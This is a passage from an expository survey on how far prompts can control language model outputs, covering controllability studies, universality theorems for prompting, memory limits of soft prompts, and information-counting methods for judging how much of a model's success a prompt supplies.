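A program that only copies would score far higher than Falcon-7b. If it prints the first token of its input, the controller can force any single-token target by putting that token first. The program is therefore k–ε controllable with k = 1 and ε = 0 on any set of such targets. The rule against trivial cases doesn't exclude it, because the program itself prints the target.

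The 97% result used the words that actually came next in Wikipedia as targets, but that doesn't make it better evidence of what the model has learned. Suppose the fixed text is "The Titanic sank in the year" and the search, given "1912" as its target, finds a prompt that makes the model print it. Judging by the results for the 75 likeliest tokens, the search would probably also have succeeded with "1913" as its target. If some prompts produce the right year and others the wrong one, finding them doesn't tell us which year the model has learned.

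When the targets are random, there is no task for the model to be good at. A token is the right output only because the experimenters drew it, and the model can get that information only from the prompt. Ten tokens have room to specify the target several times over. The prompts may have worked without naming the target or a related word, and it would be interesting to know how often that happened, but they had to encode the choice somehow.

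A weaker version of the remark is true. An evaluator can't safely conclude that a model would never produce an output just because the model gives it a tiny probability. The results for random targets show that four more tokens of input can move a token from the bottom of the list to the top.

### Ordinary requests instead of searched strings

The later paper *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies newer models and longer outputs, using the kind of request a person might type. It lets the model write a whole text and then measures a property of that text, such as its length or formality, so the reachable set is a set of measurements. A value counts as controllable only if the requests reach it from at least 90% of starting conversations.

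They don't search for good prompts at all. They draw requests at random from a range fixed in advance and calculate what they might have missed. Suppose they divide the scale of measurements into N intervals. If an interval has a probability of at least p of turning up in each draw, the chance that m draws all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one such interval is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, they need:

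m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

They also need m to be at least N. With 100 intervals, and with p and δ both set at 0.05, 149 draws are enough for them to be 95% confident that they have found every interval that turns up at least one time in twenty. A failed search for a ten-token string gives no such assurance. They warn, however, that their guarantee doesn't transfer beyond the kind of request they sampled.

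In their main experiment, they asked for a story with a given formality between 0% and 100%, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the score was off, an automatic reply gave the requested and actual scores and asked the model to try again. They tested three small models from 2025: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Without examples in the request, none of the three covered the whole scale within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. With five scored examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. The feedback often made the models overshoot.

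Coverage requires only that each level of formality turn up in response to some request, not necessarily the request for that level. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how far the results were from what they had asked for. When the prompts contained no examples, larger Qwen models covered more of the scale than smaller ones. But even the largest, with 14 billion weights, was off by about 0.25 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for choosing a level at random.

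In a more extreme case, two image generators produced the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation of their images had almost no correlation with the value requested.

Success on one task also did not predict success on another. Gemma3-4B covered the formality scale but failed to cover both options when asked separately for even and odd numbers. When asked for a specific average word length, Qwen3-4B covered only 7% of the range and tended to use stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Cheng and colleagues conclude that control is fragile and that developers should test for it instead of assuming it.

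In the conversations that Cheng and colleagues inspected, Qwen3-4B usually picked whichever of the five examples was nearest to the request and changed it a little. One example, labelled 25% formal, was "Wow I'm so tired." Asked for 25.65%, the model wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather". This scored 12%, and after one round of feedback the model wrote a different complaint about the weather that scored 25.24%.

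The examples were at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, so no request was more than 12.5 points from one of them. If the labels are accurate, a program that copied the nearest example word for word would be off by about 0.06 on average and would cover about 80% of the scale. Qwen3-4B's median error was 0.09. The examples seem to have supplied most of each answer, with the model choosing the right one and varying it.

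### Which prompts count

A reachable set depends on which inputs are allowed, and allowing more inputs can only make it larger. This helps explain why meaningless strings can force almost half of a set of random tokens, while ordinary requests to newer models often miss something as simple as a level of formality. Bhargava and colleagues allow any string of up to ten tokens and choose it after seeing both the target and the model's probabilities. Cheng and colleagues allow a template with a number in it, followed by automatic feedback. They also checked that some input could produce the formality levels they asked for, so the ordinary requests failed to get outputs that the models could produce.

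The two studies used different models and different kinds of output, so this explanation is untested. It would be easy to test by running both kinds of prompt on one model with the same targets.

The ordinary requests are better for judging skill, because someone can ask for a story that is 25.65% formal without being able to write one, and the same template works for every level of formality. The feedback gives away more of the answer, since it tells the model which way it missed and by how much, much as Clever Hans's questioners cued the horse with their head movements. Success on the first turn without examples is therefore better evidence of the model's skill than success on the fifth turn with them.

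Failure on the formality task doesn't show much, though. The percentages come from one scoring network, and a request without examples doesn't include any information about how that network assigns them. A professional editor who can write at any level of formality might still miss 25.65% by a wide margin.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between ability and control. The researchers tried to make a model's answers angrier by adding a vector to its internal activity, rather than by changing the prompt, and tested this on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training. Earlier copies could already express anger, so a method of control can fail on a model that has the relevant ability.

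Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) made a third choice of allowed prompts in *Taming AI Bots*, a few months before Bhargava and colleagues published theirs. They allow only meaningful sentences, which they define as text that someone could have written and posted on the internet, including new combinations of fragments found there. The sentences don't have to be true or even sensible. Almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish, and Soatto and colleagues exclude gibberish because it is so unlike a model's training text that nobody can predict how the model will respond. Bhargava and colleagues object that this restriction makes the results hard to use in practice, and their own searches could include gibberish.

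Soatto and colleagues call a model well trained if, for some threshold θ, every sentence it produces with probability at least θ is meaningful. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce it. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some small probability, and that with a suitable prompt it can do so almost surely. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls the assumptions behind this argument strong and adds that the probability of reaching a given meaning may be negligible in practice.

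The argument depends on the assumption that every meaningful sentence has at least one meaningful input that leads to it. Soatto and colleagues prove that a model can't be controllable without a property of this kind. But they postulate that well-trained models have it, and they note that checking would require an impossible exhaustive search. Since the assumption is very close to the conclusion, the argument is more useful as an account of what control would require than as evidence that real models are controllable.

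Restricting prompts to meaningful text also doesn't exclude dictation, since an order to print 57 is meaningful. If the postulate is true of today's models, it may be largely because they are good at repeating what someone tells them to say.

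## What theorems say a free prompt can make a network compute

A search can test only a limited number of targets and models. But mathematicians have proved that, for certain networks, every function in a very large class has a prompt that makes the network compute it. These theorems meet the stricter requirement that one prompt must work for every problem. One of them applies even to untrained networks.

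### From free weights to free prompts

In older theorems of this kind, someone chooses the network's weights. A type of network is a universal approximator for a class of functions if, for every function f in the class and every error ε above zero, some choice of weights keeps the network's output within ε of f(x) for every input x. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) surveys such results for transformers and describes a common method of proof. Researchers divide the inputs into small cubes and approximate f with a function that is constant on each cube. They then choose weights that make the network identify which cube an input is in and output that cube's constant.

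If the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and each "cube" is an interval of width 0.01, the weights hold a table of 100 values. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

For prompting, the weights have to stay the same while the function changes. The claim becomes:

There is a single network M such that every function f in the class has a prompt p for which M(p, x) ≈ f(x) on all inputs x.

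Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved this for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. They rounded the inputs and outputs to a grid, which left a finite number of functions, and designed one transformer that can compute any of them. The soft prompt acts as an index that determines which function the transformer computes.

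Suppose the input and output are each a single number and the grid has ten values. A function assigns one of ten outputs to each of ten inputs, so there are 10¹⁰ functions, and picking one takes ten digits. Writing out the function's ten outputs also takes ten digits. So even if the network stores every function, the prompt that picks one is no shorter than a list of its outputs.

Wang and colleagues needed a large transformer, but Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head, the smallest unit of an attention layer, can approximate any continuous function given the right prefix. For functions that turn one sequence into another, they used a transformer whose number of layers grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. A prefix is freer than an ordinary soft prompt because it has adjustable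 vectors in every attention layer instead of only at the input. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reported that performance dropped significantly in practice when only the input vectors were adjustable.

Neither theorem covers whatever weights training produces, despite the word "pretrained" in that title. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) object that this line of work uses synthetic transformers with weights designed to make prompting easy. They calculate that one later construction would need a prompt whose length has more than 10⁶⁴⁰ digits just to memorise two short input–output pairs.

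### The prompt as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a single transformer of fixed size can be prompted to compute any computable function, meaning any function a computer program could compute with enough time and memory. Each function has its own prompt, which works for inputs of any length.

The prompt is a program for a very simple machine. The machine has two endless tapes divided into cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head that points to one cell on each tape. An instruction can move a head by one cell, write a 0 or 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell contains a certain digit, or halt. Qiu and colleagues encode an input of 0 as the two cells "10" and an input of 1 as "11", so that neither looks like blank tape. This program turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0:

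1. Move right.
2. If the cell contains 1, jump to step 5.
3. Write 1.
4. If the cell contains 1, jump to step 6.
5. Write 0.
6. Halt.

In their notation, which has a vocabulary of 23 tokens, this program is a prompt of 15 tokens.

The transformer interprets the program, executing one instruction at a time and recording what happened. Given an input of 1, it records a move to the right, a jump forward by three instructions, a written 0 and a halt, and then prints the answer. It has no tapes, so before each step it must work out from this record where the heads would be and what the cells under them would contain. A head's position, for example, is the number of moves to the right minus the number to the left. Attention computes averages instead of totals, so Qiu and colleagues add a rescaling step that removes the effect of dividing by the length of the record.

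With a different prompt, the same network can check whether the brackets in a text balance. The number of tokens it has to write is roughly proportional to the number of steps the program takes.

Qiu and colleagues point out that their prompts can't list every answer, because a prompt is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. The network can't store all the functions either, because it is also finite. Qiu and colleagues also limit the time available for converting the input into tokens and extracting the answer, so the computation can't happen in those steps.

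These prompts clearly supply a method, because whoever wrote the program had to know how to compute the function. Similarly, a new laptop can do anything someone has written a program for, but we don't usually conclude that it can already do accounting.

The theorem also assumes an idealised network that uses exact arithmetic, attends only to the best-matching tokens, and can write as many intermediate steps as it needs. The intermediate steps are essential, because according to an earlier result that Qiu and colleagues cite, transformers that don't write them out can't even compute whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The network's weights are again chosen for the purpose, so the theorem doesn't establish how well any trained model can run programs.

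### An untrained network with a table in its prompt

The designers of all these networks arguably put the important skill into the weights, whether it was looking up functions or running programs. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) studied a network with no designed-in skill, drawing every weight at random and doing no training. Their network converts the input into a vector, applies a single attention layer with one head, and reduces the result to one number. They proved that, with probability 1, such a network can approximate any Hölder function on a bounded, smooth set of inputs, such as a sphere, given the right soft prompt.

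A function is Hölder if, for some constant C and some α above 0 and at most 1, it satisfies:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C ‖x − x′‖^α

With α = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition. Smaller values of α allow the function to change more sharply over short distances.

Hsu and Lai give an explicit recipe for the prompt. It starts with n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, called support points, and the function's value yᵢ at each of them, possibly with some random error. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a statistical method from 1964, uses such a table to estimate the function at a new point x. It averages the known values and gives more weight to nearby points:

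estimate = (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth, h, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the function is x², the support points are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and h is 0.1. At 0.3, the formula gives about 86% of the weight to the value at 0.25 and 13% to the value at 0.5. The estimate is 0.087, and the correct answer is 0.09.

An attention layer also computes a weighted average. Each prompt vector pᵢ contributes a number to the average with weight exp(sᵢ), where the score sᵢ, or logit, depends on pᵢ and the input. The network therefore reproduces the estimator if the scores match the exponents in the formula and the contributed numbers match the values yᵢ.

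To match the scores, Hsu and Lai expand the exponent:

−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h² = −‖x‖² / 2h² + x·xᵢ / h² − ‖xᵢ‖² / 2h²

The first term on the right is the same for every support point, so it contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator of the estimator and cancels. The other two terms are a linear function of x plus a constant. The network's scores also have this form, whatever its weights, so the right choice of pᵢ makes the scores equal to those two terms.

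The input also attends to itself, which mixes an unwanted number into the average. Hsu and Lai deal with this by adding a constant β to the score of every prompt vector, which multiplies the prompt's weights by e^β and leaves the input's weight unchanged. With β = 10, the input's weight relative to the prompt's falls by a factor of about 22,000.

The recipe requires pᵢ to satisfy only linear equations, one for each coordinate of x, one for the constant (which includes β) and one for the value yᵢ. A point on a sphere has three coordinates, so there are five equations, and in most of Hsu and Lai's experiments each prompt vector had 256 entries to adjust. A solution is guaranteed unless the equations are redundant or in conflict, which has probability zero with random weights.

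Each prompt vector thus encodes one row of a table, the location xᵢ and the value yᵢ. The encoding depends on the network's random weights, so a network with other weights would need different vectors for the same table. The network adds only the averaging, which attention does even before training.

The recipe's error depends on the size of the table. Ignoring logarithms, Hsu and Lai prove that the average squared error is at most proportional to:

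n^(−2α/(2α + d))

Here d is the dimension of the set of inputs, which is 1 for a curve and 2 for the surface of a sphere. For α = 1 and d = 1, the exponent is −2/3, so making the error bound a hundred times smaller requires 100^(3/2) = 1,000 times as many vectors in the prompt. It requires 10,000 times as many for d = 2 and a trillion times as many for d = 10. The vectors also get longer. For the curve, the bound on their length eventually grows like n^(2/3), so a thousand times as many vectors may each be a hundred times as long.

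In general, no statistical method can do much better from n noisy values, so the network is about as accurate as the table in its prompt allows. The table is its only source of information about the function.

Hsu and Lai tested the recipe on noisy values of a function defined on a sphere. The prompted random network's errors nearly matched those of the Nadaraya–Watson formula. When they trained the weights and used no prompt, the network did about as badly as one that always outputs zero, because a single attention head with only one token to attend to can compute only a linear function plus a constant. They also searched for prompts by gradually adjusting the vectors. In the fully random network, this found no useful prompt, even though the recipe had produced one that worked.

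### What an untrained network's success implies

Hsu and Lai conclude that, for approximating functions in this sense, "pretraining is optional". If we say a network can do whatever some prompt makes it do, then a random network can do anything that we can express as a Hölder function on a bounded set. A random network has learned nothing, so passing this test doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Requiring a single prompt to work for every problem doesn't fix this, because the random network meets that requirement too.

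Aaronson's comparison for the chess-playing waterfall works well here, and it shows that the network contributes nothing that the prompt writer didn't already have. If we remove the network and apply the Nadaraya–Watson formula to the same table, we get nearly the same answers with less work, since we no longer have to translate the table into the network's code.

People don't prompt real models with thousands of enormous, specially calculated vectors, and trained models given ordinary text are far more constrained. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that even soft prompts could not flexibly reprogram a pretrained network to arbitrary targets. Tuned prefixes also did little with an untrained network in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where those tuned on a randomly initialised GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, barely beat always guessing the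 most common answer.

Prompts also can't make a given network compute everything. Wang and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, no soft prompt of any length can make a single transformer layer produce both desired outputs for certain pairs of inputs. The inputs in their examples end with the same token. The prompt's contribution at that position depends only on the prompt and the shared token, so it can't push the two outputs in unrelated directions. Meyer and colleagues later removed most of the conditions. Hsu and Lai's network avoids the problem because each of its inputs is a single, distinct token.

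Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved further limits for hard prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. For some sets of questions, no transformer of the standard kind they study can give every possible set of answers, even with prompts whose length grows as a fixed power of the answers' length. They also proved that deciding whether a working prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time. This result concerns the worst case, and searches for short prompts often succeed.

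Two of their other results are easy to overstate. The first is that if a prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to every question with the same length and last token, because the prompt takes nearly all the attention. For example, suppose that no token can get more than 22,000 times the attention of another. With a prompt of 22 million tokens, a one-token question then gets at most 0.1% of the attention. But the length needed depends on the model, and the theorem gives no figure for real models.

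The other result is that a short prompt hardly changes the average surprisal per token of a very long answer. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that short prompts do little for long tasks, but the average can miss a large effect because each token's surprisal is measured given the correct tokens before it. A request to answer in French makes the first few French words much more likely, and after that the preceding French text is enough to make more French likely. The average over ten thousand words may barely change, even though the request has changed the whole answer.

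The objection about real prompts is good, but accepting it means changing the test from "some prompt works" to "some prompt of a permitted kind works".

### Memory limits and caps on prompt length

One obvious restriction is to cap the prompt's length. A cap would be easier to enforce than Greenblatt and colleagues' requirement that prompts be "reasonable", and it would exclude long tables.

A theorem by Meyer and colleagues helps show what a cap would achieve. They proved that, when a transformer's weights stay fixed, the number of input–output pairs it can memorise through a soft prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Unlike the universality theorems, this one covers any transformer in their framework whose vectors have a maximum length.

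The proof is a counting argument, like the earlier one about eleven-token outputs. If two prompts are similar enough, the network's outputs will be almost the same, so there is a limited number of prompts with noticeably different effects. If there are more noticeably different lists of outputs than that, some lists are out of reach. For k outputs of m vectors each and a prompt of mₚ vectors, this happens once:

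k > (mₚ / m) × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

Here r is the maximum length of a vector, ε is the permitted error, and L is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change in its input. As k rises further, the proportion of lists that some prompt can produce falls exponentially.

As a rough illustration, if r = 30 (the order of magnitude Meyer and colleagues give for BERT), ε = 1 and L = 1,000, then the ratio of logarithms is about 5, so a prompt of 100 vectors can fix at most about 500 arbitrary output vectors. Raising L to a trillion increases this limit only to about 1,400. Hsu and Lai's recipe uses one prompt vector for each row of its table, and no other encoding could reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

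Meyer and colleagues also prove a limit on what a transformer can memorise, however long the prompt, and suggest that this is why models do worse with very long inputs. That seems unlikely, because with the same r and ε, BERT's 768-entry vectors and L as low as 1, the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 10¹³⁶⁵ items.

The linear limit is more useful, but it concerns arbitrary lists of outputs, nearly all of which have no pattern. The answers to a real task often follow a rule, which can be short. Qiu and colleagues' program for checking brackets has a few dozen instructions and works on texts of any length. A cap on prompt length can therefore stop a prompt from supplying a long table of answers but may still leave room for a method of working them out.

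A short prompt can also select a function that the network has stored. If Wang and colleagues' transformer contained only 1,000 functions, three digits would be enough to pick one. In a trained model, selecting a stored function would be elicitation, which a good test should allow. If a short prompt works on a great many problems whose answers follow no simple rule, most of the information in those answers must have come from the weights.

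Whether a prompt counts as short depends on the number of problems. Fifty tokens is short for a test with ten thousand questions but long for a test with ten. Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt's score on a sample of problems is guaranteed to carry over to new problems of the same kind only if the sample is large compared with the prompt's length. For a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's and a sample of 100 problems, their theorem implies that 43 tokens can be too many. They construct a transformer and a set of problems for which, at least 95% of the time, there is a 43-token prompt that solves every problem in the sample but at most 5% of problems overall.

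For soft prompts, the linear limit requires bounds on how large the vectors can be and how precisely the network responds to them, as well as on their number. A vector of 256 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 4,096 bits, about 240 times as much as a token from Llama 3's vocabulary. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that capacity a model can use.

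## Counting how much of the answer a prompt contains

A ten-token prompt can't contain the answers to a thousand exam questions, because there are far fewer such prompts than possible sets of answers. The same kind of counting lets evaluators put an upper bound on how much of a model's success a prompt could have supplied, even when they can't tell what the prompt means. The counting is easy for multiple-choice answers but harder when a few bits of information can save a great deal of work.

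### Room for an answer key

With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are |V|ᵏ hard prompts of k tokens, so a prompt of that length holds at most k log₂|V| bits. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, about the size of Falcon's, gives at most 16 bits per token. Bhargava and colleagues used ten tokens to make a model output one randomly chosen token, so their prompt could hold about 160 bits but needed to specify only about 16.

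The answers to 100 four-option questions take 200 bits to encode. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so 12 tokens can hold the whole answer key. Such a prompt would look like gibberish, and the model would need some way to decode it. But if a 12-token prompt raises the score on that exam from 25% to 100%, counting bits alone can't rule out that the prompt contains the answers.

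With 1,000 questions, specifying the answers takes 2,000 bits. If a ten-token prompt, which holds 170 bits, raises a model's score from chance to perfect, at least 1,830 bits must have come from elsewhere. There are only 2¹⁷⁰ such prompts and 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys, so under any code, the prompts can specify at most one key in every 2¹⁸³⁰. The other bits may have come from the weights, or the model may have worked out the answers from the questions.

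Smaller improvements are easier to misjudge. Ten tokens, or 170 bits, could in principle take a model that knows nothing from 25% to about 47% on 1,000 questions. Using 2 bits per answer, the same 170 bits would supply only 85 answers and raise a guesser's score from 250 to about 314. A better code slightly improves every guess instead. Suppose the prompt leads the model to give one option a probability of 47.5% and each of the others 17.5%, and these probabilities are accurate. The average surprisal of the correct answer is then 1.83 bits instead of 2, which saves 170 bits over 1,000 questions.

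### The two-part rule

To apply this accounting to any task, suppose Alice wants to send Bob the correct answers y₁, …, yₙ to questions x₁, …, xₙ. Both of them have the questions and the same frozen model. Alice can encode each answer using the model's probabilities, which costs its surprisal. Or she can first send a prompt p, at a cost of L(p) bits, and then encode the answers using the model's probabilities with that prompt. The prompt pays for itself if:

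L(p) + Σ −log₂ P(yᵢ | p, xᵢ) < Σ −log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The prompt has to reduce the total surprisal of the correct answers by more than its own description length. Listing answers in the prompt can't account for the excess.

"Work step by step" is about five tokens, or at most 85 bits. If it reduces the surprisal of each correct answer by 9 bits, the reduction on a single sum is smaller than the prompt's length, and the model gets no credit under the rule. Over ten sums the reduction totals 90 bits, which is more than the prompt's length. Over all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers it would total 72,900 bits, and the prompt's length accounts for at most 85 of them. "Output 57" helps only with the 38 sums whose answer is 57 and makes the right answer less likely on the rest.

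The rule holds however Alice found the prompt, even if she looked at the answers and tried every possible prompt, provided that she and Bob agreed beforehand on a code for prompts. If the correct answers were random draws from the model's unprompted probabilities, the chance that there is a prompt that saves her at least m bits overall would be at most 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

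This is a version of the minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. The principle selects the model M of some data D that minimises L(M) + L(D | M) (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, 2026). Here the prompt takes the place of M.

A prompt can pass for reasons that have little to do with skill. For example, a model may give "57" a low probability only because it usually starts its answers with "The". An instruction to reply with a number would then save several bits on every sum. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, to avoid confusing format with capability. For a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can compare just the probabilities of the four options.

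A prompt that supplies a method can also pass. The rule for carrying in addition takes perhaps forty tokens, fewer than 700 bits, and helps with any number of sums.

### The same problem with probes

Researchers who study the insides of networks have faced much the same problem. They often train a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's internal vector for a word to predict, for example, whether the word is a noun or a verb. A probe that does well may have found the network's knowledge of grammar, or it may have learned the grammar from its own training examples.

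Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on the real task and on a control task. The control task gives each distinct word a random label, so that only the probe can learn it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe has used relevant structure in the network, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods.

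Random labels make an odd comparison, though. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task. The best probe for the control task therefore memorises each word's label and ignores context.

*Probing via Prompting* used trained prefixes as probes. A prefix scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although tests on untrained networks had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe contributes to the score on random labels, since a probe that learned them without the network's help should be able to learn them from any network. A trained network presumably makes words easier to tell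 apart, which helps with looking up memorised labels.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to describe the labels, given the network's vectors. This measure reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Two probes may both score 95%, but if one needs far more bits to do so, less of its result comes from the network's vectors. They found this measure more stable and informative than accuracy.

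Evaluators can adapt the control task to prompts by shuffling the answers among the questions, running the same prompt search again and measuring how much the score rises. If it rises nearly as much as before, prompts of that kind can hold enough information to supply the answers. The prefix result is a reason for caution, because a trained model may also be better than an untrained one at using answers stored in a prompt.

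### How much text fits into one vector

The limit of 17 bits per token applies only to hard prompts, because a soft prompt can use any vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text one vector can make a frozen model reproduce. For each text, they put a new vector in front of it and tuned that vector for up to 5,000 steps to make each next token more likely. They counted a length as reproducible if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text for each one.

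Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from one vector. It did equally well on old books, which it may have seen in training, and on fan fiction published after its release. When Kuratov and colleagues tried random sequences of words, where knowledge of English helps little, the limit fell to 792 tokens.

The vector removed almost as much surprisal from the random texts (4,541 units on average) as from the books (4,866), although the random texts were half as long. Each model perfectly reproduced texts below a certain total surprisal. Above that level, the vector reduced the surprisal by a roughly constant amount. This supports measuring prompts by surprisal rather than by the length of the output.

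The unit of those figures is uncertain. Kuratov and colleagues define the quantity in bits but give no unit in their tables, and common machine-learning software uses natural logarithms by default. If they used that default, the figures are in nats, each about 1.44 bits, and the figure for books is about 7,000 bits. The vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, so the measured gain is only 7% of the vector's theoretical capacity if the figures are in bits, or 11% if they are in nats.

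The file that stores the vector is larger than the text. If L(p) is the size of that file, the model gets no credit under the two-part rule for reciting the text, which seems right.

Two other studies found similar effects. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, got Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce all 60 of their test passages, most about 200 tokens long, from one vector each. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, used two vectors, one of them repeated to fill the input, to make the same model produce up to 724 tokens in a single pass. The model didn't receive its own earlier output as input, so it wasn't just continuing a text that the vectors had started.

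Even by the lower figure, one vector has carried about 4,500 bits, or 265 times as much as a Llama 3 token can hold. That would be enough to store the answer key to more than 2,200 four-option questions. The key is useful only if the model can find the right entry for each question, and Sastre and Rosá couldn't get the model to do anything with a stored passage except recite it. But they had tuned their vectors only for recitation, whereas someone who tunes a vector to answer the test questions is directly optimizing it to work as an answer key.

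Soft prompts therefore need a much stricter limit than text. In a model with vectors as long as Llama-3.1-8B's, the 256 vectors that Zhang and colleagues fitted could hold 16.8 million bits, while 256 tokens of text hold about 4,350. Kuratov and colleagues found that usable capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and they got a smaller Llama model to reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. One way to get a fairer figure for L(p) is to round the vectors' numbers more and more coarsely until the score drops, then count the bits in the coarsest version that still works.

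### Short prompts for memorised text

The same accounting can show that a model has memorised something. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) count a text from the training data as memorised if some prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model produce it exactly. They define the adversarial compression ratio as:

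ACR = (tokens in the text) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it)

A text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1, although the definition allows for other thresholds. This definition was proposed partly because of a flaw in an earlier one, which counts a text as memorised if any prompt elicits it. Under the earlier definition, a text would count as memorised even if the prompt quoted it and asked the model to repeat it.

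The search for the shortest prompt starts with five random tokens and changes them to make the target text more likely. If it succeeds, it runs again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. It can miss shorter prompts, so it gives only a lower bound on the ratio.

By this test, Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public training data, had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations. Llama 2 produced a 16-word quotation when given the request "Give me a famous quote" and two extra tokens, one of which was "imper". The quotation began with "Imperfection". When Schwarzschild and colleagues told the model not to give famous quotes, almost the same number of extra tokens still produced the quotation.

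As a check, they tried 100 random strings and never found a shorter prompt. This result was almost certain. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt even one token shorter.

Their other, more informative check used sentences from news articles published after the models' training. Again, they never found a shorter prompt, even though news is far more predictable than random tokens. Kuratov and colleagues found that a very small Pythia model could compress books nearly sevenfold, to roughly 5 bits per token, while a token in a Pythia prompt can hold almost 16 bits. In principle, prompts a third as long as the sentences had enough room to specify them. Either the search was too weak to find such prompts or the models couldn't decode them. So a hard prompt may convey far less in practice than its capacity suggests.

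The prompt "Count from 1 to 1000" is an exception that Schwarzschild and colleagues mention. It is short and its output is very long, but the model has presumably learned how to count rather than memorised that sequence. They leave such cases aside because their main concern is copyright in creative works, but these cases matter most to anyone interested in skills. A high ratio shows that something in the weights produced the text, but not whether it was a stored copy or a procedure.

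### When the answer adds no information

The main objection to counting bits is that the hardest part of a problem may contain no information in Claude Shannon's sense. A number determines its prime factors, so someone who already has the number gains no information, by his definition, from being given the factors. But finding the factors of a 600-digit number can take an enormous amount of computing, and a model that is given them in the prompt doesn't have to do any of it.

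Measuring surprisal with a real model deals with the simplest version of this. Suppose the number is the product of two 1,024-bit primes. A model that can't factor it gives the right prime a tiny probability. Stating that prime in the prompt therefore adds about 1,024 bits to the prompt's surprisal and removes about as many from the answer's, so the two-part rule gives the model no credit.

The two-part rule fails when the same factors help with many problems. RSA is a widely used encryption system in which anyone who can factor a public number can read the messages. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 messages of 128 random bits each, all encrypted with the same public number. One of that number's prime factors fits into 61 tokens of prompt. Given this prompt, a model that can do long arithmetic could decrypt every message, and the total surprisal would fall by about 128,000 bits. By the two-part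 rule, more than 99% of that drop would come from somewhere other than the prompt. The model would carry out the decryption, but anyone with the prime and a short program could do the same.

In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues defined V-information, which counts only the information a limited reasoner can use. V is the set of prediction methods available to that reasoner. The V-information that X carries about Y is how much the average surprisal of Y falls when the reasoner can use X, assuming it uses the best method in V both with and without X. If V contains only fast methods, a large number carries almost no V-information about its factors, while a prompt that states the factors carries a lot.

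This answers the objection about factoring. But V-information measures only how much a prompt helps a given reasoner, not whether the prompt supplies a method or reminds the reasoner to use one it already had. The prime would carry 128,000 bits of V-information about the messages, even though it is only 1,024 bits long. By the same reasoning, "work step by step" would carry 72,900 bits about the sums.

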